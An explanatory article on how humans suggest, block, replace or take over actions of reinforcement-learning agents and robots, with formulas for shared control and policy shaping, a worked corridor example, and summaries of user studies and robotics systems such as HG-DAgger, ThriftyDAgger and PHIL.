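# Human actions in reinforcement learning: suggesting, overriding and reweighting what an agent does, and what the agent learns from it

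## How a learning agent chooses actions, and where a human can enter

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns a task by trying actions and receiving numerical rewards for what follows. It is used for tasks ranging from playing video games to assembling car dashboards with robots. In the simplest setup, a designer writes the reward, starts the training and leaves the agent alone. Learning this way can be slow and dangerous. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi (2021) point out in *A Survey on Interactive Reinforcement Learning* that basic methods can need millions of tries to find a good way of acting. Saunders, Sastry and colleagues (2017) argue in *Trial without Error* that an agent with no prior knowledge has to try a catastrophic action, or one much like it, before it learns to avoid it.

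Researchers have therefore had a human supervisor watch the agent while it learns. The supervisor can propose an action, block one, take over the controls for a while, or change the probabilities from which the agent draws its next action. If the supervisor keeps correcting the agent's mistakes, the agent may come to depend on the corrections. It is also not obvious what the agent learns about its own actions when the supervisor's action is carried out instead.

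### The parts of a learning agent

A person has moved to a new town and drives to work every morning. In this example, the *state* is everything about the situation that matters to the next choice, namely the junction the driver has reached and the time. An *action* is an option available in that state, such as turning towards the bridge. A *reward* is the number that follows an action. If each minute on the road subtracts one point, a five-minute stretch brings a reward of −5.

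Researchers usually describe such a problem as a Markov decision process. It consists of the states, the actions, the probability that a given action in a given state leads to each possible next state, the rewards, and a discount factor γ (gamma) between 0 and 1. The discount factor makes rewards count for less the further in the future they are, unless γ = 1, in which case later rewards count as much as immediate ones.

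The agent's *policy* gives its probability of taking each action in each state. If a driver at a junction turns towards the bridge on 80% of mornings and towards the tunnel on the rest, the driver's policy there gives the two turns probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. The *action value*, or Q-value, is the total future reward the agent can expect after taking an action in a given state and following some policy from then on. It can differ considerably from the immediate reward. If each minute of driving has a reward of −1, a turn towards the bridge that takes two minutes and leads into a twenty-minute queue has an immediate reward of −2 and an action value of −22.

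Action values guide the agent through long stretches of uninformative rewards, but an agent that always follows them can miss better actions. A driver who always took the road with the best estimate so far would never find out that an untried road is faster. *Exploration* means deliberately trying actions other than the one with the highest estimated value. *Reinforcement Learning with Human Advice* (Najar and Chetouani, 2020) describes two common methods. An ε-greedy agent takes the action with the highest estimated value most of the time and a random one with a small probability ε (epsilon). A softmax agent makes each action's probability proportional to e raised to its action value, so it chooses between two actions with values 1 and 0 with probabilities of about 0.73 and 0.27.

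The estimates have to come from somewhere. The *critic* is the part of a learning system that produces them, much as the driver carries in mind a rough figure for each road and corrects it after each trip. One standard rule for the correction, Q-learning, works like this:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

Here s is the state, a the action taken, r the reward, s′ the next state, and α (alpha) the learning rate, which sets how far one experience moves the estimate. The maximum is over the actions a′ available in s′. Suppose the driver's estimate for the bridge road is −20. The drive to the next junction takes five minutes, a reward of −5, and the best turn from there has an estimate of −10. Together these give a new figure of −15, five points better than expected. With a learning rate of 0.2 and no discounting, the estimate rises from −20 to −19. In actor-critic systems,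 a second component, the actor, holds the policy. The same kind of error adjusts the policy, so an action that turned out better than the critic's estimate becomes more probable.

Q-learning uses the value of the best turn at the next junction, whichever turn the driver takes there. Sarsa, a closely related method, uses the value of the action the agent takes next. If habit leads the driver to take a turn worth −14, the fresh figure for the bridge road is −19 instead of −15, and the estimate hardly moves. Sarsa is an *on-policy* method because it learns the value of the way the agent actually behaves, including its lapses. Q-learning is *off-policy* because it learns about one policy from steps chosen by another, as the driver might learn the fastest route from a colleague's trips. Off-policy learning matters a great deal when a human acts, because the agent's experience then includes steps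 that the human chose.

The *replay buffer* stores past steps, each usually consisting of a state, an action, a reward and the next state, which the system uses repeatedly to train the agent. Some robot systems keep more than one buffer. In *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2024) used one for human demonstrations, usually 20 to 30 of them, and another for experience gathered during training. They drew equally from the two.

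### Actions, ratings and recorded demonstrations

Najar and Chetouani follow the flow of information through the agent and find four places where a person can enter: the reward, the value estimates computed from it, the policy derived from those estimates, and the final decision about what to do now. Human actions enter late, at the policy or the decision.

A rating judges something the agent has already done, as when a passenger calls out "good" or "bad" after each turn a driver makes. It comes too late to prevent a mistake, and "bad" doesn't tell the driver which turn was right. But it does give the agent information promptly. *Combining Manual Feedback with Subsequent MDP Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning* (Knox and Stone, 2010) uses the example of chess, where a typical reward is +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for every move that does not end the game. A trainer who comments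 on each move supplies far more information than that, because the trainer already has a view of where the move leads. However, the reward is correct by definition, while human trainers make mistakes, get bored and often accept behaviour that could be better.

Demonstrations recorded in advance show the whole task done well, but they leave out the states a learner reaches through its own mistakes. An agent that copies recorded driving will sooner or later make a small error and arrive at a junction the recording never shows, where further errors become more likely. Luo, Dong and colleagues (2023), in *RLIF*, describe the known result that the loss from plain copying can grow with the square of the task's length, while methods that collect an expert's corrections in the states the learner itself reaches reduce this to linear growth. A takeover is also a kind of demonstration, usually a short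 one, but it starts from whatever state the agent has reached.

The borders between these groups are blurry, and the surveys draw them in different places. Najar and Chetouani define advice as something a teacher can communicate without performing the task, so saying "turn left here" is advice but taking the steering wheel is not. *A Survey on Enhancing Reinforcement Learning in Complex Environments* (Rashidi Laleh and Nili Ahmadabadi, 2024) uses a category called "human feedback as policy", which includes both suggestions at any step and direct changes to action probabilities or values. "You should have turned left" falls between the usual groups because it names an action but comes too late for anyone to take it.

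Algorithms can use the same human signal in different ways. When a person presses a "wrong" button, the algorithm can lower the reward, or it can leave the reward unchanged and lower the probability of choosing that action again, which is known as policy shaping. Arzate Cruz and Igarashi do not apply that name to every such method. If "bad" simply removes an action from the available choices, they consider it a change to exploration rather than to the policy. The more useful test is probably whether the human input acts directly on the choice of action. By that test, a button press can count as a human action or as a rating, depending on how the program uses it.

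### The formula for shared control

When a human and an agent share the choice, the actions carried out follow neither one's policy. They follow a mixture:

executed policy = g × human's policy + (1 − g) × agent's policy

The number g is the probability that the human acts at this step, and the formula applies to each available action separately. *Q-OIL* (Teegavarapu, Poddar and colleagues, 2026) models the human in the same way, with a gating function g that determines when the human acts and a human policy that determines how. A person may be good at judging when to act but bad at choosing what to do, or the reverse.

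Suppose a learner driver has an instructor with a second brake pedal. As the lights turn amber, the learner would brake with probability 0.6. The instructor takes over with probability g = 0.5 and then always brakes, so the car brakes with probability 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.8. The value of g can range from 0, where the learner drives alone, to 1, where the instructor makes every choice.

The formula mixes the probabilities of actions rather than averaging the commands. If the human would steer left around a tree and the agent right, a g of 0.5 sends the car left half the time and right half the time, not straight into the tree. No one can recover the two policies from the car's behaviour alone. A learner who brakes eight times in ten with no instructor present produces the same figure of 0.8 as one who has an instructor's help, but is safer to leave alone. At each step, the *proposed action*,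 which the agent's own policy selected, is distinct from the *executed action*, which was carried out.

In practice, g is rarely constant. Teegavarapu and colleagues let both g and the human's policy depend on the last several states and actions, because a supervisor may wait to see whether a robot is really stuck. If the agent can decline suggestions, g is the probability that the human makes a suggestion and the agent follows it. A supervisor who sees the proposed action before it takes effect can also make g depend on that action, by stopping only dangerous actions.

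*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) gives a still wider description, which covers any rule that takes the agent's policy and the current state and returns probabilities for the executed actions. The rule may depend on the whole policy, as when a supervisor first runs the agent in a simulation and then decides whether to let it proceed. No person needs to be involved, since a damaged motor also makes the executed action differ from the proposed one.

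### The corridor example

We can follow the consequences with exact numbers in a small invented example. A delivery robot starts at S and can take one of two routes. The long route completes the delivery. The short route leads to a doorway, D, where the robot can either cross a freshly varnished floor to complete the delivery or turn back without delivering.

| State | Action | Reward | What follows |
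|---|---|---|---|
| S | long | 6 | The task ends |
| S | short | 0 | The robot moves to D |
| D | cross | 10 | The task ends |
| D | back | 0 | The task ends |

There is no discounting. Crossing damages the floor, but the reward does not reflect the damage. A supervisor at the doorway knows this and, whenever the robot proposes "cross", replaces it with "back" nine times in ten. On the tenth, the robot crosses and receives its reward of 10. The supervisor does nothing at S.

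In the formula, g is 0 at S and 0.9 at D, and the human's policy at D is "back" with certainty. This supervisor steps in only when the robot proposes "cross", but that doesn't affect the executed policy, because replacing "back" with "back" would change nothing. The supervisor also leaves the rewards unchanged, so a robot that proposes "cross" but is made to go back receives the ordinary reward for going back, which is 0. Anyone who cared about the floor would presumably want the robot to take the long way, but no number in the table represents that preference.

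### From ratings to takeovers

Much of the early work began with human ratings and moved towards influencing the choice of action. In 2010 Knox and Stone tested eight ways of combining a learned model of a trainer's ratings with ordinary reward, two of which affected only the choice of action. In *Reinforcement Learning from Simultaneous Human and MDP Reward* (2012), they found that these two did best on two simulated control tasks, and they let the trainer step in during learning. A year later, *Policy Shaping*, by Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues, treated "right" and "wrong" labels from a simulated teacher as direct evidence about the policy. In 2017 Saunders and colleagues had a human watch agents play Atari games and block actions that the researchers had defined as catastrophic. More recent work lets people take over real robots. In 2023 Luo, Dong and colleagues trained a robot by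 treating the human's decision to intervene as a penalty. The 2024 system of Luo, Xu and colleagues, in which a person takes control with a 3D mouse, reached near-perfect success on most of its tasks after one to two and a half hours of training. Work in 2026 has extended this method and begun to reduce the need for human intervention. *ROVE* (2026) applies takeovers to humanoid robots and assumes that their quality is mixed. In *UniIntervene* (2026), Deng, Gao and colleagues trained a model to notice unproductive exploration and steer the robot out of it, which cut human interventions by 57% compared with the best earlier systems. In its successor, *UniIntervene++* (2026), an agent that learns alongside the robot's policy decides when to intervene, what corrective action to take and when to return control, with human takeover kept as a safety backstop.

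## Choosing the form and the moment of human action

The forms of human action differ in how much control they leave the agent and in what they require of the person. The person may need to know the right action or only recognise a wrong one, and may have minutes or a fraction of a second to decide. The table orders the forms by how much authority they give the human.

| Form | What the person must know | How fast the person must react | What the agent receives |
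|---|---|---|---|
| Suggestion | A good action for this state | Before the agent's next choice | One named action, which it may decline |
| Shift in action probabilities | Roughly which actions are better or worse | At leisure, if the shift stays in force | A lean towards or away from some actions |
| Block | That the proposed action is bad | Between the proposal and its execution | One action ruled out |
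| Replacement | A better action than the proposed one | Between the proposal and its execution | One action carried out in place of its own |
| Takeover | How to carry on from the agent's present state, and when to hand back | Early enough to recover | A run of states with the human's action in each |

### From suggestion to takeover

A wrong suggestion does limited harm if the agent can decline it, but a late one may be useless. In *Human Engagement Providing Evaluative and Informative Advice for Interactive Reinforcement Learning* (Bignold, Cruz and colleagues, 2020), people advising an agent had half a second per step to press a key. A suggestion does, however, carry a lot of information. Bignold and colleagues calculate that naming one of eight actions supplies log₂ 8 = 3 bits, while "right" or "wrong" supplies one.

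Shifting the probabilities requires less precise knowledge. Someone who knows only that the tunnel is usually slow in the mornings can make a driving agent less likely to choose it and leave the rest to the agent. The person also doesn't need to react quickly, because they can set the shift before the agent reaches the junction. However, an action whose probability is reduced to 0.05 will still happen about once in twenty visits, so shifting probabilities is a poor way to prevent serious damage.

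A block can prevent damage, and the person only has to recognise a bad action. The agent then chooses again. The system has to remove the blocked action for that step, or the agent may propose it again. The agent learns little from the block alone. If one of eight actions is right and the agent has no idea which, ruling out a wrong one gives the agent log₂(8/7), or about 0.19, bits of information. With only two actions, a block amounts to a replacement. In the corridor example, the delivery robot that is forbidden to cross the doorway can only turn back.

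Replacing single actions also keeps the person from getting a feel for the controls. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) describes this problem in DAgger, an older imitation learning method. In DAgger, an expert gives the right action for each state the learner reaches, and a weighted coin toss at each step decides whether the expert's action or the learner's is carried out, for example by a car. Drivers steer by watching how the car responds. When the car follows their steering only some of the time, the wheel seems to lag and they may overcorrect, so the recorded actions are no longer what a good driver would normally do.

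A person who takes over has uninterrupted control, but must be able to perform the task from whatever awkward position the agent has reached. By contrast, people can rate behaviour they could not perform themselves, as Goecks, Gremillion and colleagues (2018) point out in *Efficiently Combining Human Demonstrations and Interventions for Safe Training of Autonomous Systems*. In their system, a person watched a simulated drone try to land on a small pad, and took over by holding down a joystick trigger whenever it went wrong. The system added the person's actions to its training data and updated the policy straight away. Demonstrations followed by takeovers produced better landings than the same amount of human effort spent on demonstrations alone, and needed 32% less data on average.

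### Advising the next action or judging the last

When nothing dangerous is about to happen, the supervisor may not need to stop the agent, and can instead tell it what to do next or judge what it has just done. Krening (2018), in *Newtonian Action Advice*, compared these two methods with 24 people who were not experts in machine learning. Each participant trained two agents to find an injured person in a simple game and bring them to the exit while avoiding radiation.

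People trained both agents by speaking, and both agents used the same learning method. People could comment to the critique agent in any words. Software sorted the comments into positive and negative, and the agent used them for policy shaping. With the advice agent, people could say only "up", "down", "left" and "right". Afterwards they rated each agent from 0 to 10 for intelligence, performance, speed of response, clarity about how it used their input, and how frustrating it was to train. The advice agent did significantly better on all five. It also earned more reward and took less time to train, although people gave both agents about the same number of inputs.

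*The Human Experience in Interactive Machine Learning* (Feigh and Krening, 2018) reports the participants' reasons. One felt "powerless to direct future actions" with the critique agent, especially when it was about to jump into the radioactive pit. Another did not understand what the agent would do with a criticism. Participants thought an agent was intelligent when it did what they told it to do, learned quickly and needed little input.

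These reasons also point to a weakness in the comparison. The advice agent obeyed every instruction immediately, while a criticism only changed how likely the other agent was to repeat an action. Participants may have liked the advice agent as much for its obedience as for accepting instructions about the future. The agents also differed in permitted vocabulary and speech processing, which makes the comparison harder to interpret.

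Bignold and colleagues ran a cleaner but small test with 20 university students who had no experience of machine learning, assigning ten to each form of input. The task was Mountain Car, a standard problem in which a weak car must rock back and forth in a valley until it has enough speed to climb out. The best policy is simply to keep accelerating in the direction the car is already moving, and the researchers explained this to everyone beforehand. One group could press a key for "left" or "right", and the agent always took that action. The other group could agree or disagree with the agent's last action. Agreeing added 1 to the agent's reward, and disagreeing subtracted 1.

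The people who suggested actions were right almost twice as often as those who judged the agent's actions. They also gave input on more than twice as many steps, and on nearly twice the share of the steps available to them. About 66% of the judgements were positive, which fits earlier findings that people would rather praise an agent than correct it.

The difference in accuracy is very unlikely to be due to chance (p ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹¹, where p is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the two forms were equivalent). The evidence for the other results is weaker. Bignold and colleagues counted p-values up to 0.1146 as significant, instead of the usual 0.05, and 0.1146 is the exact p-value of one of their own comparisons. At the usual threshold, the difference in the number of steps is significant (p = 0.037), but the difference in the share of steps is not.

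Bignold and colleagues suspect that much of the gap in accuracy comes from delay. If a person presses "right" a moment too late and the suggestion reaches the agent one step on, it is usually still correct, because neighbouring states in Mountain Car usually have the same best action. A late "disagree" usually applies to the wrong action, because an untrained agent rarely takes the same action twice in a row. The pattern of mistakes supports this explanation, since suggestions went wrong mostly in the middle of the valley, where the best action changes. In a task where the right action changed at every step, late suggestions would presumably be much less accurate, and their advantage over judgements could shrink or vanish.

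### Suggestions that last for several steps

Advising an agent at every step is tedious. Krening's Newtonian action advice agent reduced the work by letting a suggestion persist, much as an object keeps moving until a force acts on it. A setting called friction determines how soon the suggestion wears off.

The agent immediately follows a new suggestion for S steps, even if its own policy proposes a different action. It also stores the suggestion for every state it passes through during those steps. If it returns to one of those states, it takes the stored action. A newer suggestion for the same state overwrites the older one. In states without advice, the agent acts on what it has learned from reward. The designer sets S by multiplying the number of seconds a suggestion should last by the number of steps per second. Krening recommends starting with two to eight seconds. At two steps per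 second, a four-second suggestion would last eight steps.

With S = 5, a simulated teacher needed only two suggestions, "down" and then "right", to guide the agent along the shortest route, which took 10 steps and gave a reward of 102 in every episode. That route passes next to the radiation. With four suggestions, the agent stayed away from the radiation, took 12 steps and received a reward of 100. Krening considers the lower reward acceptable because the agent did the task the way the teacher wanted. The agent keeps following stored advice after the teacher leaves, but it cannot learn from reward to abandon a bad suggestion, which it follows until someone overwrites it.

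This caused trouble in another simulation, in which the teacher had advice for every square but offered it on only 20% of steps. The agent with S = 5 started better than one with S = 1 but then fell behind. It had followed suggestions until it reached walls and had stored those suggestions for the squares beside them, so it kept hitting the walls for many episodes. Krening argues that a human would soon have noticed and corrected it. That is plausible for someone watching one agent closely, but less so for someone who is tired or looking after several.

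Feigh and Krening then tested which features of the agent people cared about. Another 24 people each trained four versions of the agent in a game where they could see everything. One version followed a suggestion for a single step and another for five. A third followed suggestions only with a certain probability, and a fourth waited two seconds before acting. People liked the five-step version best and found the delayed one the most frustrating.

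The delay looked much less harmful in harder surroundings. *Effect of Interaction Design of Reinforcement Learning Agents on Human Satisfaction* (Srivastava, Frazier and colleagues, 2021) repeated the comparison in Minecraft mazes that the teacher could see only in part, with 24 people in one experiment and 30 in another. In the second maze, which had water that ended the attempt with a penalty, the delayed agent was the least frustrating of the four, perhaps because the pause gave people time to think. The agent that obeyed 60% of the time did worst in both experiments, taking more steps, earning less reward and getting the lowest ratings.

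This is a problem for the idea of letting an agent decline suggestions. When asked what had frustrated them, 67% of participants in the first experiment and 50% in the second mentioned whether the agent did as they told it. But this agent ignored people at random. An agent that declined only for good reasons might frustrate people less, especially if it could show them those reasons, but neither experiment included such an agent.

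Frazier and Riedl (2019), in *Improving Deep Reinforcement Learning in Minecraft with Action Advice*, tested agents that decline advice for a reason. They built a map with high walls and a hedge corridor, where many places look almost identical, and rewarded the agent for reaching a character on the far side. In a method called Feedback Arbitration, the agent checks its confidence in its own action values and consults the adviser only when that confidence is low. They compared this with a version of Newtonian advice that used the same check but let each suggestion last for two steps. The adviser was a program that gave advice on either 5% or 1% of steps and was right either always or half the time.

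Both agents learned much faster than an agent without advice, even though that agent could take 1,500 actions per episode instead of 1,000. Even advice that was wrong half the time was better than none. The agent with persistent advice learned fastest. It used an average of 57 pieces of advice per episode, and the other used 42, although the adviser offered both the same amount.

The lower figure seems to reflect misplaced confidence rather than efficiency. The Feedback Arbitration agent spent a lot of time tracing the hedge walls, and Frazier and Riedl think it became confident there without good reason, so it stopped consulting an adviser who could have led it away. Persistent suggestions guided the other agent through the confusing stretch. If this explanation is right, letting an agent decide when it needs help is risky, because it may be confident when it is mistaken.

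### Blending and previewing

The interface can change what happens at a takeover. If a robot hand is gripping a drill while the operator's own hand rests open in a sensor glove, a robot that simply copies the glove at takeover will open its fingers and drop the drill. Li, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Hand-in-the-Loop*, designed a system called HandITL to avoid this on a robot with two arms and two many-jointed hands. At takeover, HandITL records the positions of the operator's fingers and the robot's. From then on, the robot reproduces changes in the operator's hand rather than the hand's absolute pose, so the robot's hand stays still if the operator's does.

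The arms work by addition. Leaving out rotation, the rule is:

target position = policy's position + gain × operator's wrist velocity × length of step

If the wrist moves right at 10 centimetres per second and a step lasts a tenth of a second, a gain of 1 puts the target 1 centimetre to the right of where the policy set it. When the wrist stops, the correction fades. In "copilot" mode the policy stays in control and the human makes small adjustments like this one, while in full takeover the human's commands dominate.

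Unlike the shared-control formula, copilot mode blends the two commands. Blending works well only when the commands are similar. When they differ greatly, as with which way to steer around the tree, a full takeover is needed.

Compared with copying the glove directly, HandITL reduced the sudden jump in the hand's commands by 99.8% in a task with a small bread clip. In a separate test of picking up and placing parts, operators finished in 42.8 seconds on average instead of 52.9, and retried a grasp once in ten trials instead of eight times. They were slightly worse at pulling the drill's trigger, succeeding in eight of ten trials, compared with all ten when copying directly. Li and colleagues attribute this to the slightly different finger mapping, which operators had to get used to. Only two operators took part.

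The system also keeps the corrections for training. An hour of them improved the policy more than an hour of new demonstrations, and copilot corrections generally helped more than full takeovers. Li and colleagues think this is because the robot stays closer to situations that its own policy produces.

HandITL makes it easier to step in, but the operator still has to anticipate the error. *Correct Robots Before They Make Mistakes* (Jiang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) addresses this with a system called PHIL. The operator wears a headset that shows the robot's planned movement as coloured trails in the real workspace. Each plan covers 30 actions at 20 per second, so the operator sees 1.5 seconds ahead, and the robot makes a new plan every half second. The operator holds a trigger to take over. The headset keeps showing what the robot would do next, and the operator releases the trigger once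 the plan looks acceptable.

The preview makes takeovers earlier and more informative. Each time the robot makes a plan that the operator continues to override, PHIL stores the plan with the movement carried out from the same position, so the agent gets one action to prefer and one to avoid. If the operator lets go while a plan is displayed, that plan counts as accepted.

Jiang and colleagues tested PHIL on tasks such as folding a towel and putting a lemon in a drawer. After five episodes of correction, policies of one type succeeded in 70.3% of attempts on average, compared with 44.0% for HG-DAgger, in which the operator watches the robot without a preview. For another type, the figures were 76.9% and 57.8%. But PHIL also trains the policy differently, by making it prefer the correction to the rejected plan, so the preview does not account for the whole difference.

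Jiang and colleagues tested the preview with the training method held fixed. When the policy learned only by copying the corrections, the preview gave no consistent benefit. Success rose from 20% to 36% on the lemon task, fell from 48% to 40% on the towel task, and did not change when the robot had to pick up a banana. With 25 attempts per condition, the fall on the towel task amounts to two attempts. When the policy learned from both the corrections and the rejected plans, the preview raised success on all four tasks, with the largest gain on the towel task, from 36% to 68%. Policies trained on early corrections also made roughly a tenth as many needless recovery movements, presumably because the operator had fewer real errors to recover from.

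### Who decides when the human acts

In PHIL the operator decides when to step in. This is also the rule in HG-DAgger, where the letters stand for "human-gated". Kelly and colleagues write it as:

g(x) = 1 if x is outside the permitted set, and 0 otherwise

Here x is the current state and the permitted set contains the states that the human considers safe. This set exists only in the human's judgement, which may draw on things the agent can't observe. The human has sole control while g is 1, and the system records training examples only then.

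Kelly and colleagues tested the rule on a two-lane road with stationary cars about 30 metres apart, both in simulation and with a real car driving among simulated obstacles. All the policies began with 10,000 recorded human actions and received about 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster and more steadily than DAgger, as measured by collisions and departures from the road. DAgger became unstable in the later rounds, when the learner had control more of the time. The researchers suspect that the lag the human driver felt was spoiling the data.

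The method depends on an attentive supervisor. Kelly and colleagues say it does not suit tasks where the expert cannot quickly spot a dangerous situation and respond. Even in slower tasks, one person can't watch a warehouse full of robots.

For that reason Hoque, Balakrishna and colleagues (2021), in *ThriftyDAgger*, let the robot ask for help. It does so if either of two estimates is too high:

ask if novelty(s) > δ or risk(s) > β

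The robot has several copies of its policy, each trained on a different sample of the human's actions. Novelty is how much the copies' proposed actions disagree in state s, which tends to be large where the robot has little experience. Risk is 1 minus a critic's estimate of the chance of completing the task, with later success counting for somewhat less. Hoque and colleagues include both because familiar situations can still be difficult. For example, a robot may have put a peg into a hole many times and still have almost no room for error.

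The human hands back control when two conditions hold together: the robot's proposed action is close to the human's, and the risk has fallen below a lower limit than the one that triggered the request. Using a lower limit keeps control from bouncing back and forth. This matters because each change of control costs time. Hoque and colleagues express the burden on the supervisor as:

burden = number of interventions × (time lost in switching + actions per intervention)

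Suppose each intervention adds a switching overhead equivalent to 10 steps. If the human performs 80 actions in total, splitting them into four interventions of 20 takes the equivalent of 4 × (10 + 20) = 120 steps, while a single intervention takes 10 + 80 = 90.

The supervisor chooses a budget, the share of steps on which the robot may ask for help, and the system calculates the limits from it. With a budget of 10%, the system sets each limit so that 10% of the states visited so far exceed it. Either estimate can trigger a request, so between 10% and 20% of those states would trigger one, depending on how many exceed both limits.

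Ten people used ThriftyDAgger to look after three simulated robots while doing a separate task that required concentration. The people did 58% better at their own task, and the robots 80% better at theirs, than with the next best method. ThriftyDAgger also succeeded 100% of the time in simulation and on a physical cable-routing task when the robot could still ask for help after training. This is a good result for the robot and human together, but it doesn't show how well the robot would do alone.

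The rule fails when the robot overestimates its chances of success in a familiar situation. Because it estimates both novelty and risk as low, it doesn't ask for help, much as the Minecraft agent stopped consulting its adviser beside the hedge. The rule also fails when the danger lies outside the goal. The delivery robot in the corridor example would assign no risk to crossing the varnished floor, because crossing completes the delivery, but a human watching the doorway would step in.

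The decision can also be left to a teacher who can give only a fixed number of suggestions. Torrey and Taylor studied this in *Teaching on a Budget* (2013), using one program to advise another in Mountain Car and Pac-Man. Under one of their rules, the teacher saves its advice for states where the choice of action matters most, measured by the gap between the highest and lowest action values. They found that the same amount of advice could have different effects depending on when the teacher gave it.

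This rule is only as good as the teacher's action values. In the corridor example, with nobody intervening, the values at the doorway are 10 for crossing and 0 for turning back, a gap of 10. At the start they are 10 for the short route and 6 for the long one, a gap of 4. A teacher with a single suggestion would therefore save it for the doorway and advise the robot to cross. Someone who knew about the varnish would do better to use it at the start to send the robot the long way round.

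## Combining the human's action with the agent's policy

At the start of the corridor, a supervisor who knows about the varnish suggests the long route, but the delivery robot's policy favours the short one. The system needs a rule for combining the suggestion and the policy into one action. Four rules are in common use. They differ in how much of the agent's policy they keep, and in whether the weight they give the human's input comes from evidence about the human or from a number the designer picks.

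### Replacing, sharing, biasing and multiplying

Hard replacement is the simplest rule. Whenever the human names an action, the system carries it out:

Pr(a) = 1 if a is the human's action, and 0 otherwise

The agent follows its own policy unless the human gives an action. This rule suits a supervisor who is nearly always right, because the agent takes the human's action regardless of what it has learned about the state.

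Control sharing follows the human only some of the time:

Pr(a = human-preferred action) = min(β, 1); otherwise the agent chooses as usual

This is the formula for shared control with g = β. In the version that Knox and Stone tested, the person doesn't have to be present. A model, H(s, a), predicts how the trainer would rate each action in each state, and the human-preferred action is the one with the highest predicted rating.

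Action biasing uses the same model more gently. The agent adds a weighted rating to its action values at the moment of choice:

a = the action with the highest Q(s, a) + β × H(s, a)

The stored action values do not change. In the corridor, with nobody intervening, the values at S are 10 for "short" and 6 for "long". If the predicted ratings are −1 and +1, the totals are 10 − β and 6 + β, so the robot takes the long route only if β is above 2. If every reward were a hundred times larger, β would have to be above 200. A suitable β therefore depends on the scale of the rewards as well as on how good the advice is.

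The product rule, which belongs to policy shaping, avoids that problem by working with probabilities on both sides:

Pr(a) ∝ Pr_agent(a) × Pr_human(a)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to", so the system divides each product by the sum of all the products to make the probabilities add up to 1. If the human's distribution gives every action the same probability, the agent's policy doesn't change. If it gives one action a probability of 1 and the rest 0, the rule becomes hard replacement, as long as the agent's policy gives that action a probability above 0.

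### How Advise turns labels into probabilities

The product rule needs a probability distribution over actions from the human, but people don't usually supply one. Advise, a method by Griffith and colleagues, derives it from a teacher's labels of "right" or "wrong" for actions the agent has already taken. The method treats each label as a noisy report on whether the action was the best one, and assumes the report is correct with probability C, called the consistency.

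Suppose an action has r "right" labels and w "wrong" ones. If the action is optimal, the probability of getting those labels is C^r × (1 − C)^w. If it isn't, the probability is (1 − C)^r × C^w. Starting from even odds, Bayes' rule gives:

Pr(a is optimal) = C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ), where Δ = r − w

Only the difference Δ matters, because a "right" and a "wrong" cancel out. This formula treats each action separately, so several actions in one state can all be optimal. Griffith and colleagues then assume that the human has a single best action in mind, which makes a "right" for one action count against all the others:

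Pr_human(a) ∝ C^Δ(a) × (1 − C)^(sum of Δ over the other actions)

Advise uses this second formula. One of the paper's reviewers objected that it contradicts the independence assumption behind the first, and another found it too strong to assume that people know only one optimal action. Griffith and colleagues replied to the second reviewer that Advise can also allow for several optimal actions, but that assuming only one gets more information from each label because "a yes to one action is a no to other actions".

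The same formula can handle suggestions. If the supervisor tells the robot beforehand to take the long route, the system can count that as one "right" label for "long". C may need a different value, though, since the people in Bignold and colleagues' experiment were right almost twice as often when suggesting actions as when judging them.

### The rules at the start of the corridor

Suppose the robot, partway through training, gives "short" a probability of 0.7 and "long" 0.3, and C is 0.8. One label for "long" makes the human's distribution 0.8 for "long" and 0.2 for "short". The products are 0.3 × 0.8 = 0.24 for "long" and 0.7 × 0.2 = 0.14 for "short", so the robot takes the long route with probability 0.24 / 0.38 = 0.63. Each further label for "long" multiplies the odds of the long route by C / (1 − C) = 4.

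| Labels for "long" | Human's probability of "long" | Product rule | Equal mix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.40 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.63 | 0.55 |
| 2 | 0.94 | 0.87 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 0.98 | 0.96 | 0.64 |

The equal mix is the formula for shared control with g = 0.5, and it has two faults. With no labels, it still moves the robot from 0.30 to 0.40, even though the supervisor has told the robot nothing. With any number of labels, it can't go above 0.65, because the robot still follows its own policy half the time. A designer could fix both faults by making g grow with the number of labels, but would then have to decide how fast it should grow.

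The choice between the two Advise formulas matters just as much. If the system treats each action separately, one label raises "long" to 0.8 but leaves "short" at 0.5, and the product rule then gives "long" a probability of only 0.41. Even a thousand such labels would raise it only to about 0.46, because "short" would stay at 0.5 without any feedback against it. A single "wrong" for the short route would, on its own, raise "long" to 0.52.

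### Tests with simulated and real teachers

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on small versions of two arcade games. Pac-Man had to eat two food pellets on a 5 × 5 grid while avoiding a ghost, and a frog had to cross a 4 × 4 grid with two cars and two water hazards. Winning added 500 points and losing subtracted 500. The teacher was a program, so the researchers could control how often it gave labels and how often those labels were right.

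All the agents used the same form of Q-learning, which also tracks the uncertainty of each action value. In the table, 0 is the score of an agent with no teacher, and the other scores show the gain in total reward over 300 episodes as a share of the maximum possible. The perfect teacher labelled every action correctly. The moderate one labelled half of them and was right 80% of the time. Reward shaping, included for comparison, adds the label to the reward.

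| Method | Pac-Man, perfect | Frogger, perfect | Pac-Man, moderate | Frogger, moderate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advise | 0.77 | 0.45 | 0.13 | 0.22 |
| Action biasing | 0.58 | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.09 |
| Reward shaping | 0.54 | 0.11 | 0.17 | 0.05 |
| Control sharing | 0.34 | 0.07 | −0.18 | 0.01 |

Advise clearly performed best with a perfect teacher, but action biasing did better in Pac-Man with a moderate one. Of two poorer teachers, one labelled only a tenth of the actions and the other was right just 55% of the time. The paper is inconsistent about which results belong to which of these two. With one of them, control sharing in Pac-Man fell to −2.87, far below the result with no teacher, while Advise stayed at −0.01.

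Control sharing follows either the human or the agent at each step, so it never combines what the two know. Its β also rises and falls at a rate the designer chose, regardless of how reliable the labels are. When the researchers enlarged Frogger to a 6 × 6 grid with four cars without changing any settings, Advise still helped, but the other three methods made almost no difference. In those three, the human's influence had faded before the agent had learned much of the larger game.

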